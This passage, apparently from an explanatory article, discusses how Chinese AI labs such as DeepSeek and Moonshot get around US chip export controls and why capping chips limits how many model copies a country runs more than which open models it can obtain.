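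The Next Web notes that DeepSeek and Moonshot, another leading Chinese lab, still run on Nvidia hardware, some of which Chinese companies bought before the controls tightened. Other Chinese companies rent chips abroad or use smuggled ones. Labs also learn from published research and train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, which saves computation. The apparent gap between labs depends partly on when they release their models, since a closed lab may withhold its best one for months.

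The comparison also measures the best single model a lab can produce, not how many people the lab can serve, which may matter more for a capped country. CSIS warned that the AI Diffusion Rule would push Tier 2 countries towards open models, whose weights the rule did not control. A cap on chips can't stop a country from downloading a good model instead of paying to train one, but it can still limit how many copies the country runs.
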